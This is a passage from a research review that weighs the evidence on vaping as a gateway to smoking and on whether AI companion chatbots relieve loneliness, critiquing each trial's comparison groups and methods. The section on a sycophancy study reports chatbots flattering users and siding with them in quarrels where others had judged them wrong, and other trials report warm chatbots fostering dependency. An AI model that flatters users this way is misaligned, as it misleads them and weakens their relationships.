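Causal methods do not always weaken the case for a gateway. Harlow and colleagues (2022), a study included in Begh and colleagues' review, also analysed PATH data. It used marginal structural models, which weight participants so that vapers and non-vapers match on recorded traits, including traits that change over time. Before weighting, adolescents who had vaped in the past month were 3.5 times as likely to start smoking as those who had not. After weighting, they were still 3.1 times as likely. Among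 those who had ever vaped, the risk was also higher for those who vaped more often, which would be expected if vaping leads to smoking, but also if the most rebellious teenagers vape the most.

Harlow's study is the strongest of its kind supporting the gateway view, but like Foxon and Niaura's, it can adjust only for traits that the survey recorded. If trouble at home or a taste for risk leads people to both vape and smoke, and the survey didn't measure it properly, a more sophisticated calculation will not remove its influence.

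### Trends in whole populations

If vaping leads many teenagers to smoke, smoking should fall more slowly than it would have without vaping, or even rise. In the American survey figures that Foxon and Niaura reproduce, past-month vaping among middle and high school students rose from 1% in 2011 to 20% in 2019, while past-month smoking fell from 11% to 4%. This is strong evidence against a gateway effect large enough to reverse the decline in smoking.

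A weaker gateway effect could still exist without showing in those figures. In Foxon and Niaura's illustration, smoking would keep falling, or at worst level off, even if the number of new smokers equaled 9% of the increase in vapers. The figures also don't prove that vaping diverted people from smoking. By 2025, vaping had fallen back to 5%, but smoking, instead of rising again, had dropped to 1.4%. Something other than vaping must have been reducing smoking, at least in those later years.

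To judge whether vaping replaces smoking or adds to it, researchers have to estimate how fast smoking would have fallen without e-cigarettes, and they disagree about how to do it. Egger and colleagues projected the earlier trends in Australia and New Zealand forward and concluded that vaping might have slowed the decline in adolescent smoking. Foxon and Niaura fitted a different curve to the earlier years and found that smoking was no higher than expected. Both curves fit the years before vaping about equally well, so researchers cannot use those years to tell which is right. In the United States, Harrell and colleagues (2022) estimated that e-cigarettes had added 1.66 million adolescent smokers between 2014 and 2019. Foxon and Niaura reject that figure as incompatible with the falling smoking rate.

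Begh and colleagues found 21 population studies of how youth smoking changed as e-cigarettes became easier or harder to get, many of them about taxes and sales restrictions. In 15, more access to e-cigarettes went with less smoking, though in three of those the link could have been chance. Four found the opposite, two of them clearly, and the other two studies found no link. The studies that supported diversion were mostly of better quality than those that supported a gateway effect, but many used the same surveys, so the 15 results are not all independent. Begh and colleagues rated this evidence, too, as very low certainty.

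Comparing countries can provide a counterfactual without projecting a trend. In *Effects of reduced-risk nicotine-delivery products on smoking prevalence and cigarette sales* (2023), Pesola, Phillips-Waller and colleagues compared Britain and the United States with Australia, which had a similar history of smoking but banned the sale of nicotine e-cigarettes. Smoking fell more slowly in Australia than in Britain, and among young people and people on low incomes it fell more slowly than in both other countries. In Japan, cigarette sales fell as sales of heated tobacco rose.

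The team described its findings as uncertain because it had little data. In Queen Mary University of London's announcement, an official of the British public body that funded the work said that "no firm conclusions can be drawn yet". The study covered only three countries, so anything else that changed in one of them could explain the difference. Hartmann-Boyce, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on effect of e-cigarettes*, called it well conducted but noted that others had found the opposite. She thought it should discourage strong assertions that vaping leads more people to smoke. That is a fair reading of the population evidence as a whole. A large gateway effect is unlikely, but a small one could exist alongside diversion without showing up in national figures.

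### Who pays for the research

Each camp is quick to look for the other's sponsors. Foxon consults for Juul Labs, an American e-cigarette maker, through the firm Pinney Associates. The preprint had no funding, and Foxon and Niaura state that Juul was not involved in it, though Foxon lists Pinney Associates as an affiliation. Niaura has received research money from the US government and a fee from the drug company Pfizer, and declares unpaid contact with Juul's staff and meals at some meetings. Selya, a critic of the British study, has links to the same companies. *Sales of Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) and Cigarette Sales* (Selya, Wissmann and colleagues, 2023), a study of American sales data that she led, had authors from Pinney Associates and Juul Labs.

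Hajek has consulted for Pfizer and received research funding from it, and his co-author Lion Shahab has taken fees from Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson. Both companies have made products to help people stop smoking, which compete with e-cigarettes, so these ties would tend to bias the two men against e-cigarettes. Another co-author, David Sweanor, had his travel to tobacco harm reduction conferences paid for. Hartmann-Boyce declares grants from Cancer Research UK, a charity.

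Researchers who argue for a gateway have less obvious commercial ties, but they can have an intellectual stake in the answer. Soneji's team worked at American universities and cancer centres. Their model used a gateway effect from a meta-analysis that Soneji had led, and an effect on quitting from one co-written by Stanton Glantz, the e-cigarette critic who disagreed with the Royal College of Physicians. The other side has similar stakes. Michael Pesko, who co-wrote Begh's review, also co-wrote one of the e-cigarette tax studies included in the review as evidence for diversion.

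CED Clinic reports that 75 studies in the Cochrane review of quitting trials named their funders, and that 8 of these had support from the tobacco or vaping industry. When the reviewers left these 8 out, their conclusions did not change. Six of the reviewers had worked on trials in the review, but they took no part in decisions about their own studies. The gateway literature has no equivalent check, but much of its data is public. Foxon's work for Juul is a good reason to read the preprint carefully, but careful readers can see that its one-day threshold is a poor choice without knowing who Foxon's clients are.

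### Two models with opposite signs

The net population effect of e-cigarettes is the gain to people who switch from something worse, minus the loss to people who would have done something better. Two American teams published estimates of this effect in 2018, one finding a net gain and the other a net loss.

The American model discussed earlier, which estimated a loss of 1.51 million years of life, comes from Soneji and colleagues. Its 2,070 extra quitters came from 3.49 million smokers who vaped and had tried to quit in the past year. Quitters counted only if they stayed off cigarettes for at least seven years, and the margin of error ran from 42,900 fewer quitters to 46,200 more. The 168,000 extra smokers came from 3.64 million people aged 12 to 29 who had tried vaping but never smoked, and the model counted only those who would be smoking daily in their late thirties.

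Levy and colleagues (2018), in *Potential deaths averted in USA by replacing cigarettes with e-cigarettes*, calculated that largely replacing smoking with vaping over ten years would save 20.8 million years of life in their pessimistic scenario and 86.7 million in their optimistic one.

| | Soneji and colleagues | Levy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | vaping as it was in 2014 | a future in which most smoking gives way to vaping |
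| Effect on smokers | almost no extra quitters | most switch or quit within ten years |
| Effect on young people | many vapers go on to smoke | vaping largely takes the place of smoking |
| Harm of vaping relative to smoking | 5% in the main estimate | 5% or 40% |
| Period | the lifetime effects of one year's vaping | 2016 to 2100 |
| Years of life | 1.51 million lost | 20.8 to 86.7 million saved |

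The two teams largely agreed on how harmful vaping is. Both used the 5% figure, and Levy's team still found a large gain when it made vaping eight times as harmful. Their results have opposite signs because they made different assumptions about substitution. Levy's team assumed that vaping would replace smoking, so its result shows how large the gain would be if that happened but is no evidence that it will. Soneji's team tried to measure what vaping was doing, but relied largely on observational studies that cannot separate the effects of vaping from the traits of people who vape.

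Almost all the years of life lost in Soneji's total come from the gateway estimate. The 168,000 extra smokers lost 1.51 million years, or about nine each, while the extra quitters changed the total by only about 3,000. If only a tenth of the extra smokers started because of vaping, and the rest would have smoked anyway, the loss would be about 151,000 years.

It is hard to tell from national smoking figures which estimate is closer. The 168,000 extra smokers are spread across 18 years of births, or about 9,300 per year, which is roughly 0.2% of Americans of a given age. A gateway effect of that size would be hard to detect after a single year of vaping, though it would add up if it recurred every year. The 168,000 amount to 4.6 new daily smokers for every 100 young people who had tried an e-cigarette. Foxon and Niaura's 0.3 days would equal about one daily smoker per 100 if daily smokers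 accounted for all of it, though they counted only teenagers who had vaped in the past month.

The result also depends on how many smokers vaping helps to quit. If vaping had helped Soneji's 3.49 million smokers as much as it helps people in the Cochrane trials, with four extra quitters per 100, about 140,000 more of them would have quit. If half of those went back to smoking and the rest gained five years of life each, the gain would be about 350,000 years. There would still be a net loss of nearly 1.2 million years if the full gateway estimate is right, but a net gain of about 200,000 years if only a tenth of the gateway effect is real.

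## Experiments that compare AI companions with other activities

Much of the evidence on AI companions comes from randomised trials, since researchers can ethically ask adults to talk to a chatbot. In most of these trials, the researchers chose what the comparison group did, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

Several of the trials measure loneliness with a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate statements such as "I feel left out". Researchers often express the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary between people. By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium.

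### Sitting alone, YouTube and strangers

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, compared a chatbot with several alternatives. They recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned each to a 15-minute activity. Some talked to a chatbot called Jessie, built on GPT-3. Others chatted with another participant or watched YouTube videos of their choice. The "do nothing" group sat with their thoughts, without a phone, company or pets. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

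| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Judged by the change in loneliness, the chatbot did 11.7 points better than doing nothing, 3.7 points better than YouTube and very slightly worse than a stranger. Nearly 5 of the 11.7 points came from the people who did nothing becoming lonelier. Few people who closed a companion app at home would then sit for 15 minutes without touching their phone, so the comparison with doing nothing probably overstates the chatbot's benefit.

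De Freitas and colleagues concluded that YouTube did not change loneliness, because the 3.1-point drop narrowly missed statistical significance. With only 37 people in the group, the drop could easily have been real. The researchers also excluded 305 of the 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question. The results held when they included those people.

Another group talked to the same chatbot under the pretense that it was a person. The deception worked on only 37% of them, and the analysis excluded everyone else. Among the 32 people who remained, loneliness fell by 9.9 points. This might mean that people get more comfort from a partner they think is human, but these 32 may simply have had the most convincing conversations.

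The team then ran a similar trial for a week. In one group, 314 people completed seven daily 15-minute chats with a version of Jessie that used GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. In the other, 362 people only reported their loneliness once a day. The chatbot users' loneliness fell during a session from an average of 36.6 to 30.7, a drop of 0.20 standard deviations. After chatting, they scored about 5.5 points lower than the control group.

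The relief seems to have worn off between sessions. Loneliness fell by about a point a day in both groups, and chatbot users averaged 36.6 before a session, no better than the control group's scores of 33 to 37 on days 2, 3 and 5. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) accepts that the benefits did not build up, calling them acute rather than durable. In a passage quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review, the team claims an effect "at the time scales of a day and a week". That is accurate if it means seven separate moments of relief, but the trial does not show that people were less lonely in general by the end of the week.

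### A journal and a fellow student

The Journal of Consumer Research version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that neither putting feelings into words nor being distracted from them is enough by itself to explain why talking to a chatbot helps. The chatbot also reduced loneliness more than writing in a journal did, according to *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary by the Thai business school Sasin of a talk De Freitas gave there.

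A trial at the University of British Columbia found no such advantage. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, describes the study, which her team later published in the Journal of Experimental Social Psychology. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group texted a chatbot called Sam, another texted a fellow first-year student, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini and was instructed to listen, show empathy and act as a supportive friend.

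404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted each other, but by only about 2% among those who texted the chatbot, Sam, and among those who kept a journal. Both texting groups sent about eight to ten messages a day, so a lack of effort doesn't explain why loneliness fell less in the chatbot group.

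According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. Sam's messages also expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, but the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards one another. Li suspects that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, and a fellow student has other advantages, such as being able to invite someone to a party.

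After the two weeks, the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. In an interview with Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li said 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of the chatbot group and 3% of the journal group. About a third of the human pairs also swapped contact details.

Writing one sentence a day hardly changes a student's life, so the journal group is a reasonable stand-in for having no chatbot. Compared with that group, two weeks with the chatbot Sam neither relieved nor worsened loneliness. Texting a fellow student was better, but the researchers had to find the partner and tell both students to write every day, and a student who gave up a chatbot would not necessarily have a willing partner.

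### Word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared chatting on Replika, a commercial AI companion, with another solitary pastime, playing New York Times word games such as Wordle. They randomly assigned 183 adults to do one or the other for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a measure of satisfaction with one's relationships and activities) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

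This result is reassuring about large effects but provides little evidence about small ones. With 155 people in two groups, a simple comparison is likely to detect a difference only if it is about 0.45 standard deviations or more. In De Freitas's trials, loneliness fell by between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations after a chat with the companion, so Guingrich and Graziano could have missed a lasting effect of that size, good or bad.

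The groups did differ on one measure, the desire for social connection. After one week and again after two, the Replika group scored about 1.9 on a five-point scale, while the word-game group scored about 1.5. The difference was gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the higher scores as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the scale measures whether people want support, company or someone to talk to "right now", so a high score might also mean that the chatbot had left them unsatisfied, or that they wanted more of the chatbot.

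People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to report a larger and usually more positive effect on their relationships, but they did not score differently on the separate social health scale. An enthusiastic user may rate Replika as both humanlike and useful even if their social life hasn't changed.

Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 14 of the Replika users were still using it, while 40 of the word-game players were still playing. This is evidence that three weeks with a companion is not enough to hook most people. It is weaker evidence about the minority who seek out a companion for themselves.

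Guingrich and Graziano also describe a larger trial, in which Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, varying the topic and whether they typed or spoke. Participants became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Without a comparison group that didn't use AI, we can't tell whether either change would have happened anyway.

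### Warmer and colder chatbots

Some trials compare a companion with a differently designed chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues assigned 1,381 people to spend 15 minutes with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a general assistant, and did not change significantly with a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People who talked to the companion felt much more "heard" than the others, which the researchers think explains most of the companion's benefit. But they had told the general assistant to be formal and to avoid personal interaction. ChatGPT and its competitors are usually friendlier, so the gap between a companion app and an ordinary assistant is probably smaller in practice.

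*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, which studied both how warm a chatbot is and how long people use it. The researchers altered Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal calculations. Adding the vector made the model more personal and eager to build a relationship, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks. They also randomised whether people talked about personal matters or politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

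At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People who had a relationship-seeking version were also about 6 points sadder when their weekly conversations ended, and this sign of attachment grew over the month. Most of these effects were strongest with a moderately warm model, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than the version with the strongest effects.

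About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They calculate that one more person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one. They identified the pattern from trends in questionnaire answers, which falls well short of diagnosing addiction, but the finding is a reason not to treat continued use as proof of benefit.

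After a month, people with warm chatbots had no better or worse emotional health than people with cold ones. The margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Any effect on social health was also small, at most about 0.1 standard deviations. These limits are much tighter than a trial the size of Guingrich and Graziano's could provide, but they apply only to the difference between two kinds of AI.

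Kirk and colleagues also found that people who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm, they compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second trial, who had talked to the AI only once and then lived as usual for a month. People who had discussed personal matters every weekday were no worse off than this group, while those who had discussed politics were better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who discussed personal matters missed the benefit of a better use of the time. But they had not randomly assigned people between the two trials, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

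### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from when the researchers measured loneliness. De Freitas's team asked people how they felt immediately after a chat, whereas Li's team compared scores from before the study with scores on day 15. Li's students also felt better in the short term, and De Freitas's chatbot users seem to have lost most of their gain by the next day. Both sets of results are consistent with chatbots giving brief relief without making people less lonely in general. Brief relief still has value, and Li herself points out that a chatbot can help at three in the morning, when a human partner would be asleep or groggy.

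The human partners were also very different. In De Freitas's trial, the partner was an anonymous paid worker whom the participant would probably never talk to again, while in Li's it was a student starting at the same university who might become a friend. Fifteen minutes with the stranger helped about as much as the chatbot did, but two weeks with the fellow student helped more than the chatbot.

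Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the students had also met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. De Freitas suggests this may be why they did better than the chatbot. This objection is a good one if the aim is to compare a human's messages with a chatbot's, because the human pairs had a head start. It matters less for a university deciding how to help new students, since being able to meet is part of what a human partner offers.

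De Freitas also questions whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. According to Li's interview with Hepburn, the team built in a memory so that Sam could pick up where a student had left off. Memory is unlikely to explain the gap between the two trials anyway, because it made little difference to most outcomes when Kirk and colleagues randomised it.

How lonely the volunteers were at the start matters more. Most of Li's students were not very lonely, so a chatbot had less loneliness to relieve. In De Freitas's research, according to Sasin, lonelier people benefited more. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of Li's study, said that students have many chances to socialise and that companions might be more useful to isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

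Few of the volunteers in any trial resembled committed users. In one survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. After a month, Kirk's participants still saw their chatbot, on average, as more of a tool than a friend. Committed users may get more out of a companion, since they chose it and kept using it, but they may also be the most likely to become dependent. An average over paid volunteers could miss both the people who benefit most and those who become dependent.

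The trials also required only 5 to 15 minutes a day, which most people can fit in without giving up time with anyone. They therefore measure the effects of a conversation better than the effects of spending an evening with a companion instead of doing something else. Most of the trials used models that are now at least two years old, and newer models may be better company or harder to stop using.

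### The waiting list in the Therabot trial

Therabot is a treatment rather than a companion, but its trial raised the same problem of choosing a comparator. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025) reports on 210 adults, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms, who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 got Therabot for four weeks and 104 went on a waiting list for it, according to The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research. The developers had trained the chatbot on material based on established psychotherapy, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

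Suppose symptoms improve by 5 points with the chatbot, 2 points with no treatment and 1 point on a waiting list. A trial that compares the chatbot with the waiting list would show a benefit of 4 points, although the chatbot is only 3 points better than no treatment. If a human therapist would also improve symptoms by 5 points, the chatbot has no advantage over therapy.

In the MindSite News letter *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network objected that the trial compared people who used Therabot with people who did nothing, and that Therabot's developer had run the study. Both points are fair, though the psychologist's profession competes with Therabot.

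The waiting list is defensible because researchers usually test whether a new treatment is better than none before comparing it with the best available, and a waiting list lets them promise everyone the treatment eventually. Tappin's point that some patients would otherwise wait months for a therapist is a weaker defence, because the people in the trial were waiting for Therabot and knew it. The trial is good evidence that using Therabot helps more than waiting for it. No group in the trial had a human therapist, so the results can't support the suggestion, which Tappin found in the university's press release and in media coverage, that the chatbot rivals human therapy.

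Huang, Wu and Yang designed a trial that assigned young adults with anxiety to one of three groups for four weeks. An AI gave the first group online cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A human whom participants believed to be an AI gave the second group the same therapy, and the third group received nothing. The deception lets the researchers compare the quality of the help without people's beliefs about AI affecting the results. It also removes any comfort that patients get from knowing that a person is listening, which may be a large part of what a therapist provides.

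### Strangers and a critical AI in the sycophancy study

The *Science* paper on sycophancy used two disputed baselines, one for how often chatbots flatter people and one for how the flattery affects them. An earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 models on several sets of questions. In one set of 3,027 general requests for advice, the human answers, from Reddit and advice columnists, endorsed what the user had done 39% of the time, and the models did so much more often.

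Another set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them, which shows that chatbots often excuse behaviour that strangers condemn. The human figure for these posts is zero because of how the researchers selected them.

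Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human answers probably reflect American norms, and say they wanted to measure how common sycophancy is, not to define how a model should behave. This is a sound defence of the measurement, but it does not justify treating Reddit's verdict as what users would otherwise have heard.

In the experiment on real quarrels, 800 people talked to either the sycophantic or the non-sycophantic AI, then rated how right they had been on a seven-point scale. The average was about 5.2 in the sycophantic group and 4.2 in the other. The sycophantic group was also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

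With only these two groups, it's impossible to tell which AI changed people's minds. If people who had merely thought about their quarrel would have rated themselves 5.2, the flattery had no effect and the non-sycophantic AI lowered people's ratings by a point. If they would have rated themselves 4.2, the flattery accounts for the whole difference. The distinction matters because, in one experiment, the researchers had told the non-sycophantic AI to condemn the user. A third group that talked to nobody would have helped settle which AI had the effect, and a fourth that talked to a friend would have answered Tappin's question.

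It is also unclear how many participants were in the wrong, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology. The researchers asked for conflicts similar to ones in which strangers had blamed the writer, but nobody heard the other person's side of the participants' own conflicts.

The strongest part of the defence is that the sycophantic AI was realistic. Cheng and colleagues checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Participants also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again, which suggests that companies have a commercial reason to keep their models flattering. But the obvious comparison for estimating how much harm a better design would prevent is an AI that asks about the other person's point of view without condemning the user.

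### Comparators still missing

None of these trials assigned people to spend time with a close friend, use a peer-support forum or scroll through a social media feed. The sycophancy study used Reddit replies to judge chatbots, but its participants did not post on Reddit themselves. YouTube was the closest any trial came to a social media feed. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that De Freitas's companion also did better than video games and social media, but De Freitas lists neither among the comparisons. Social media is a serious omission because it and YouTube were the most popular answers when De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people which technologies they used to cope with loneliness. Nobody mentioned an AI companion.

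Time with friends is harder to study, because researchers can't supply a close friend to someone who doesn't have one. They could recruit people who have friends and randomly assign some to phone a friend and others to use an AI companion. The results would apply only to people with someone to phone, and the trial would also have to record how often the friend answered. For isolated people, a telephone befriending scheme is a more realistic comparison. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers phoned people two to five times a week for about 10 minutes, and loneliness fell. Researchers could test an AI companion against such calls.

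Another option is a deactivation experiment. In a November 2026 trial by Zhao and colleagues, 625 people gave up AI assistants, either for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, but the researchers found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

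These results do not transfer easily to companions, since only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The same trial with regular users of Replika or Character.ai would be more informative, but the users most attached to a companion would probably be the least likely to enroll, since Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

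## What AI use displaces in users' daily lives

In the trials with assigned activities, researchers chose what people did instead of talking to a chatbot. When people use chatbots at home, nobody records what they gave up to do so. Researchers have tried to find out by asking users about their lives, following them for a year, reading their online posts, and paying them to stop using chatbots.

Much of this work tests the displacement hypothesis, which is older than chatbots. In 1998 the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that among people new to the internet, those who used it more talked less with their families and became lonelier. When the team followed up with the same people a few years later, most of the bad effects had disappeared. Kraut has since co-written two of the main studies on AI. AI could also have the opposite effect, since someone who saves an hour of work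 by using it can spend that hour with friends.

### What users say

Most young people who use AI as a companion also have a strong in-person friendship. About 93% of the young people in the Gallup study had at least one, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), and 33% had used AI as a companion. Even if all of the 7% without such a friendship were companion users, at least 26 of every 33 companion users, or nearly four in five, had one.

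Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) describes a poll of 11- to 25-year-olds in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, but 68% found it easy to discuss such things with friends and 61% with parents. In Muldoon and Mullally's UK survey of 1,160 people aged 18 to 24, the usual reasons for using an AI companion were curiosity (66%), life advice (50%) and entertainment (45%). Only 10% mentioned friendship. When asked about the benefits, 3% chose feeling less alone.

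Fox News reports that when the American charity Common Sense Media published a survey of teenagers in 2025, its chief executive said this was a generation "replacing human connection with machines". The survey gives this claim little support. According to Dazed, a large majority of the teenagers preferred talking to people, and only 6% spent more time with AI companions than with friends. But the 6% figure doesn't rule out replacement, because a teenager who now spends seven hours a week with friends instead of ten, and the other three with a chatbot, wouldn't be counted in it.

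A companion can displace only as much time as a user spends on it. In the UK survey, 92% of respondents used one for about half an hour a day or not at all. But Character.ai reported in 2023 that its active users spent up to two hours a day on the service, so a small group may be giving up a lot of time for other activities.

What a user would do without AI can differ from one conversation to the next, even for someone with friends. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey of companion users, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. One of them argued with a boyfriend about how often to have sex and wrote to ChatGPT about it instead of telling friends. Although this person has friends, they would probably have talked to no one about the argument without AI. Other conversations look more like replacements for talking to people. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and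 Anderson, 2026) reports that some users in another poll from the same centre thought a chatbot had given them better advice than family or friends might have.

Users who have friends also can't always reach them. The 59% of companion users who would generally rather talk with friends and family may still open an app at two in the morning, when nobody is available. Users asked what they would have done last night without the app also have to guess, and they may say they would have called their sister because it is more flattering than saying they would have watched videos until they fell asleep.

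National trends are no better as a guide. YouGov found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026, while chatbot use was becoming more personal. But only about 15% of Australians had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot, so chatbots would have had to end loneliness for two-thirds of them to account for the 10-point fall. In other countries, human conversation was declining well before ChatGPT existed. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (Association for Psychological Science, 2026) describes an analysis of 22 studies whose participants carried audio recorders. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year, or 28% in all. Someone who starts using an AI companion now may be replacing text messages that had already replaced phone calls.

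### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured three kinds of engagement: how much the chatbot was part of users' daily lives, how much they used it for companionship, and how much they told it about themselves. They measured wellbeing in both surveys, and time spent with other people in person only in the second.

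At the second survey, people who used chatbots more heavily spent less time with other people. The standardised coefficient was −0.17 for intensity of use, −0.14 for companionship and −0.15 for self-disclosure. A coefficient of −0.17 means that people whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, after adjustment for age, sex, relationship status and how long they had used chatbots. People who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing, with a coefficient of 0.14 to 0.15, even after adjustment for wellbeing a year earlier.

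Multiplying the two coefficients gives the part of the link between use and wellbeing that runs through reduced in-person contact. For intensity, this is about −0.17 × 0.14, or −0.02, which is tiny. The remaining −0.06 could be due to chance, but that doesn't show it is zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link, but their coefficients suggest that it explains only about a quarter of the total of −0.08.

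A bigger problem is that the first survey did not ask about time spent with other people, so nobody can tell whether heavy users had lost contact with people during the year or had never had much. Suppose someone's closest friends move away in March. By the summer this person sees fewer people, feels worse and talks to Character.AI every night. The data would look the same as if the chatbot had replaced time with friends, although it had not. Adjusting for wellbeing a year earlier would not correct for this, because the friends had not yet moved away.

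Intensity of use in the first survey had almost no direct link with wellbeing a year later (−0.03, which could be due to chance). It predicted lower wellbeing only through continued heavy use, which Zhang and colleagues measured at the same time as the wellbeing it was supposed to affect.

Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, most of them because they had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. Intensive users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to come back. The study makes heavy use look worse than it is if the missing heavy users were mostly doing well and enjoying the chatbot, or better than it is if most were doing very badly. Zhang and colleagues applied a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. They based the estimate partly on how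 many tasks people had completed on Prolific. The correction is convincing only if that number affects who returns but is otherwise unrelated to their wellbeing.

Surveys taken at a single time suggest that a user's social circle matters at least as much as the amount of use. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness, while the size of a person's social network was among the factors that did. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that an earlier study from Zhang's laboratory found lower wellbeing among users with few social ties who went to companions for emotional support. This is some evidence against the view that companions do the most good for isolated people. But isolated people who seek support from a chatbot are probably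 in more distress than those who don't, whether or not the chatbot helps.

### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot

More frequent surveys can show whether a change in chatbot use comes before or after a change in loneliness. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to make more social use of chatbots at the next, four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the following survey.

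The second finding depends on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. They measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people with less of it again turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots did not predict a significant loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Dunn argues that a person's sense of connection is stable, so a few months with a chatbot would not be expected to change it much. That is reasonable, but the evidence for harm still rests on one survey question. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

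*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys, and that between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time. "Social" use included asking for advice on life decisions, which many people would not call companionship. The researchers also asked about events such as moving house or a breakup. A breakup tended to lower people's sense of connection but did not lead them to use chatbots more. This is some evidence against the idea that sudden misfortune drives both loneliness and chatbot use, though a slower change, such as a deepening depression, could still drive both.

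### Replika users on Reddit

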